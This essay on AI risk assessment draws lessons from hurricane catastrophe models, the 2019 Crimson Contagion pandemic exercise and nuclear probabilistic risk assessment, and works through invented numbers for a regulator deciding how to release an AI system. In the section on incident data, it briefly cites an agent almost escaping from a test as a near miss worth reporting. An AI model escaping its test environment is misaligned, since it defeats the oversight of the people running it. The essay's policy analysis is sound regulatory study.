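Before 1992, American insurers mostly based hurricane premiums on their own past claims. Few severe storms had hit Florida in the preceding decades, while many more people had moved to the coast, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. When Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992, the modelling company Applied Insurance Research estimated within hours that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers thought this far too high. The total came to about $15.5 billion, several insurers failed, and the rest of the industry began to buy catastrophe models.

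These models first simulate tens of thousands of years of storms that resemble the historical record. They then estimate the wind damage to each insured building and apply the terms of the policies to find the insurer's loss. If losses exceed $1 billion in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the insurer has a 1 per cent annual chance of losing more than that amount. Repeating this calculation for every size of loss produces the risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick described.

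Insurers had a commercial reason to use the models, but homeowners had reason to distrust them because higher estimates meant higher premiums. In 1995 Florida created a commission of outside specialists, including statisticians, engineers and a meteorologist, to check hurricane models against published standards. Insurers can use a model to justify home-insurance prices only if the commission has accepted it.

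The models are still incomplete despite review. Early estimates of the losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were much too low, partly because modellers had given little attention to the possibility that New Orleans's levees would fail. But they could compare their estimates with insurance claims and correct the models before the next storm.

Cyber catastrophes are much harder to model than hurricanes. Touzet and colleagues point to missing data on rare, expensive attacks, the ease with which an attack spreads between connected systems, and attackers who adapt to new defences. Hurricanes don't seek out weak targets, and each one damages a limited region, whereas a flaw in widely used software could affect companies in both Miami and Tokyo within minutes.

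Common measures of financial risk can hide this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer has a 99 per cent chance of losing no more than $10 million in a year, whether it covers houses or computer networks. In the worst 1 per cent of years, it loses an average of $15 million on houses and $1 billion on networks. A rule based on the $10 million figure, which bankers call value-at-risk, treats the two as equally risky. For extreme risks, Touzet and colleagues prefer expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years. But that average depends on the largest losses, for which cyber modellers have the least data.

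Insurers have responded by refusing to cover some of the risk. From 2023, Lloyd's of London required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks. AI developers and regulators face a similar problem with AI-assisted attacks, but the public has no comparable way to avoid the losses.

### A pandemic exercise with a real sequel

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, travellers returning from China carried a new strain of influenza that infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000. Officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states took part, along with local health departments and hospitals.

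The department's draft report that October described many of the problems that followed within months. Officials disagreed about which agency was in charge, the government lacked the money to respond, and the country could not quickly make enough masks, other protective equipment or ventilators. States did not know how to request supplies, and officials were unsure how to use emergency powers to order production.

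Little changed before COVID-19 arrived. The government had issued an executive order on influenza vaccines in September 2019, but hospitals still ran short of masks in March 2020. That month the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which suggests that nobody had settled who was in charge.

The exercise had identified real weaknesses, but officials had only a few months between the draft report and the outbreak, too little time to build mask factories. The shortages were also known before the exercise. The government had used up much of the national stockpile's masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully replaced them. This suggests that the main obstacle was getting the government to spend the money, and that another exercise would not have removed it.

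Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza pandemic. Laboratories already knew how to test for influenza and doctors had drugs to treat it, so the scenario gave planners less reason to worry about the testing failures that held back the response to COVID-19. The script assumed 586,000 American deaths. This was not a forecast, although American COVID deaths passed that number in the spring of 2021. Organisers of AI exercises could improve on Crimson Contagion by giving each finding a responsible official, a budget and a deadline for checking whether anything has changed.

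### Which conditions carry over to AI

Reactor and hurricane models became useful under four conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Reactors | Hurricanes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Many component failures, few meltdowns | Over a century of storms and many insurance claims | Partial and mostly voluntary reports |
| Stable designs | Plants run for decades | Storms do not adapt, and buildings change slowly | New models every few months |
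| Independent review | Weak in 1975, formal by 1989 | Florida's expert commission | Developers often choose and pay the reviewer |
| A regulator able to demand the analysis | Operators need a licence | Insurers need to justify their prices | Strongest in the EU, weaker in American states |

**Incident data.** Nuclear engineers could make up for the lack of data on meltdowns by counting failures of parts such as pumps. AI researchers can do something similar for misuse by measuring how often attackers complete a particular step, and they can test some forecasts directly, as the laboratory trial with novices did. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. Requiring developers to report near misses, such as an agent almost escaping from a test, would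 give modellers the closest equivalent to the nuclear industry's data on failed parts.

**Stable designs.** Rasmussen's team refused to apply its estimate to the reactors of the year 2000, because engineers would have changed the designs by then. AI developers change their designs much faster. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper problem: nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. It compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This problem matters most for loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI itself, and less for cybercrime, where many of the steps depend on criminals and their victims.

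**Independent review.** Florida's experts do not work for the modelling companies. Ziosi and colleagues report that an AI developer often selects and pays its assessor, decides what the assessor examines and may be able to block publication of bad results. They list remedies such as pooled funding, a regulator that assigns the auditors and a legal right to publish critical findings. The NRC accepted in 1979 that the review of Rasmussen's study had been inadequate. Ten years later, it set up a formal committee to examine the draft of a successor study of five plants.

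**Some regulators can demand a risk analysis.** Nuclear operators have good reason to cooperate when they need a licence. After Fukushima, Japan's regulator went further and required them to carry out and disclose a probabilistic risk assessment every five years. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents, but it doesn't license models in advance.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to work within these limits. In their method, an assessor lists what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, then traces paths from these to harm, both forwards and backwards. The assessor chooses a band about an order of magnitude wide for likelihood, rather than a precise probability, and another band for severity, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

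Giving a risk as a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but it can make decisions harder. For misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows. If an assessor can only narrow each of these to a tenfold range, the product has a 1,000-fold range, such as one in 100,000 to one in 100. A regulator with a limit of one in 1,000 could not tell whether that risk was acceptable, but would at least know which of the three estimates to improve.

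Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and find that all five mix probabilities with fixed requirements. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies on probabilities least. To certify a submarine, engineers need verifiable evidence, such as a pressure test. The programme does not accept probabilistic assessments because nobody can verify them. Engineers still use probabilities to study new hazards, including fires in lithium-ion batteries.

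For AI, Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and they want research on systems that developers can prove are safe. This demand goes further than the practice they cite, since a reactor that survives every accident on a list can still have an accident that isn't on the list. Regulators can write fixed rules before provably safe AI exists. For example, they could require that dangerous cyber tests run on machines with no internet connection, which an inspector can check without understanding the model.

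### The danger of a precise number

The most serious objection to risk models is that they can do harm. People who see a precise-looking number may accept a risk they would have refused if they had known how little anyone understood it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a "false sense of precision", especially when officials use them to compare very different risks.

Rasmussen's team stated in its nuclear study that it had made no judgement about whether the risk was acceptable. But when the study came out, the NRC announced that people living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance a year of dying in a reactor accident, and called the risk very low. Lewis and colleagues found that people had used the study to judge whether reactors were safe enough, and that its summary, the part most policymakers read, did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty.

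Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects more broadly that companies adapt to rules, for example by splitting up a system so that each part stays below a threshold, and that better risk models cannot solve this problem. He is right that models will miss such responses if they assume fixed behaviour. But modellers can include some of them, as they do when they assume that better odds of success attract more attackers. His objection is therefore a reason to test rules against evasion, not to stop estimating risk.

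The best reply to the charge of false precision is that a regulator who refuses to estimate a risk still has to allow or forbid the product, and so relies on an unstated estimate that nobody else can examine. Lewis and colleagues could show that Rasmussen's team had mishandled shared failures because the team had written down its assumptions and probabilities.

The reply works only if outsiders can follow the calculation. The nuclear study was public, but Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" and had great trouble tracing its reasoning. An AI company that publishes a single figure and keeps the model secret can persuade people with a number that outsiders can't check.

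The NRC's 1979 response would suit AI regulators well. The NRC told its staff to state the wide uncertainty whenever they compared the study's results with other risks, and to send out copies only with the critical review. An AI regulator could also add a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer would need to show an estimate below one in 10,000. This would reward developers for producing better evidence rather than a more convenient best guess.

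### Choosing without an agreed probability

Sometimes even a risk's order of magnitude is in dispute. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making in the early 2000s to choose policies in that situation. The analyst looks for a policy that does acceptably under many assumptions, rather than the best policy under the most likely forecast. American water agencies have used the method to plan for an uncertain climate.

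Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a developer may release a capable AI system to the public immediately or must first limit it to vetted customers for six months. The table gives invented net benefits to society, in billions of dollars. Regret is how far a policy's result falls short of the best available result in the same scenario.

| Scenario | Public release | Vetted release first | Regret, public | Regret, vetted |
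|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little misuse | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Moderate misuse | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Severe misuse | −60 | −5 | 55 | 0 |

Immediate release is better if little misuse follows, which may well be the most likely outcome. But its maximum regret is $55 billion, compared with $3 billion for vetted release. A regulator who wants to avoid a very bad mistake would choose vetted release without needing agreement on the probabilities.

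A regulator who preferred to compare averages would need those probabilities. If moderate misuse has a 20 per cent chance, immediate release has the higher average as long as the chance of severe misuse is below about 3.8 per cent. A regulator would release the system at once if an expert put that chance at 2 per cent, but would wait if the expert put it at 6 per cent. Experts on AI risk often disagree by much more than that, so comparing averages could make the choice look settled when it depends on which expert the regulator asked.

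This method also has a weakness, because its answer depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. Suppose someone adds a fourth, in which criminals already have an equally capable system and defenders urgently need this one. If immediate release would bring a $10 billion benefit and a delay would cost $50 billion, vetted release now has the greater maximum regret, at $60 billion. A company that wanted a quick release would have an incentive to propose such a scenario.

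Analysts run a policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, and change the policy to address it. In this example, the regulator might keep the six-month delay but give hospitals, power companies and software makers access from the first day. It could also set conditions in advance for changing the delay. For example, it might end the delay early if there is evidence that criminals already have a comparable system, or extend it if attacks by vetted users rise.
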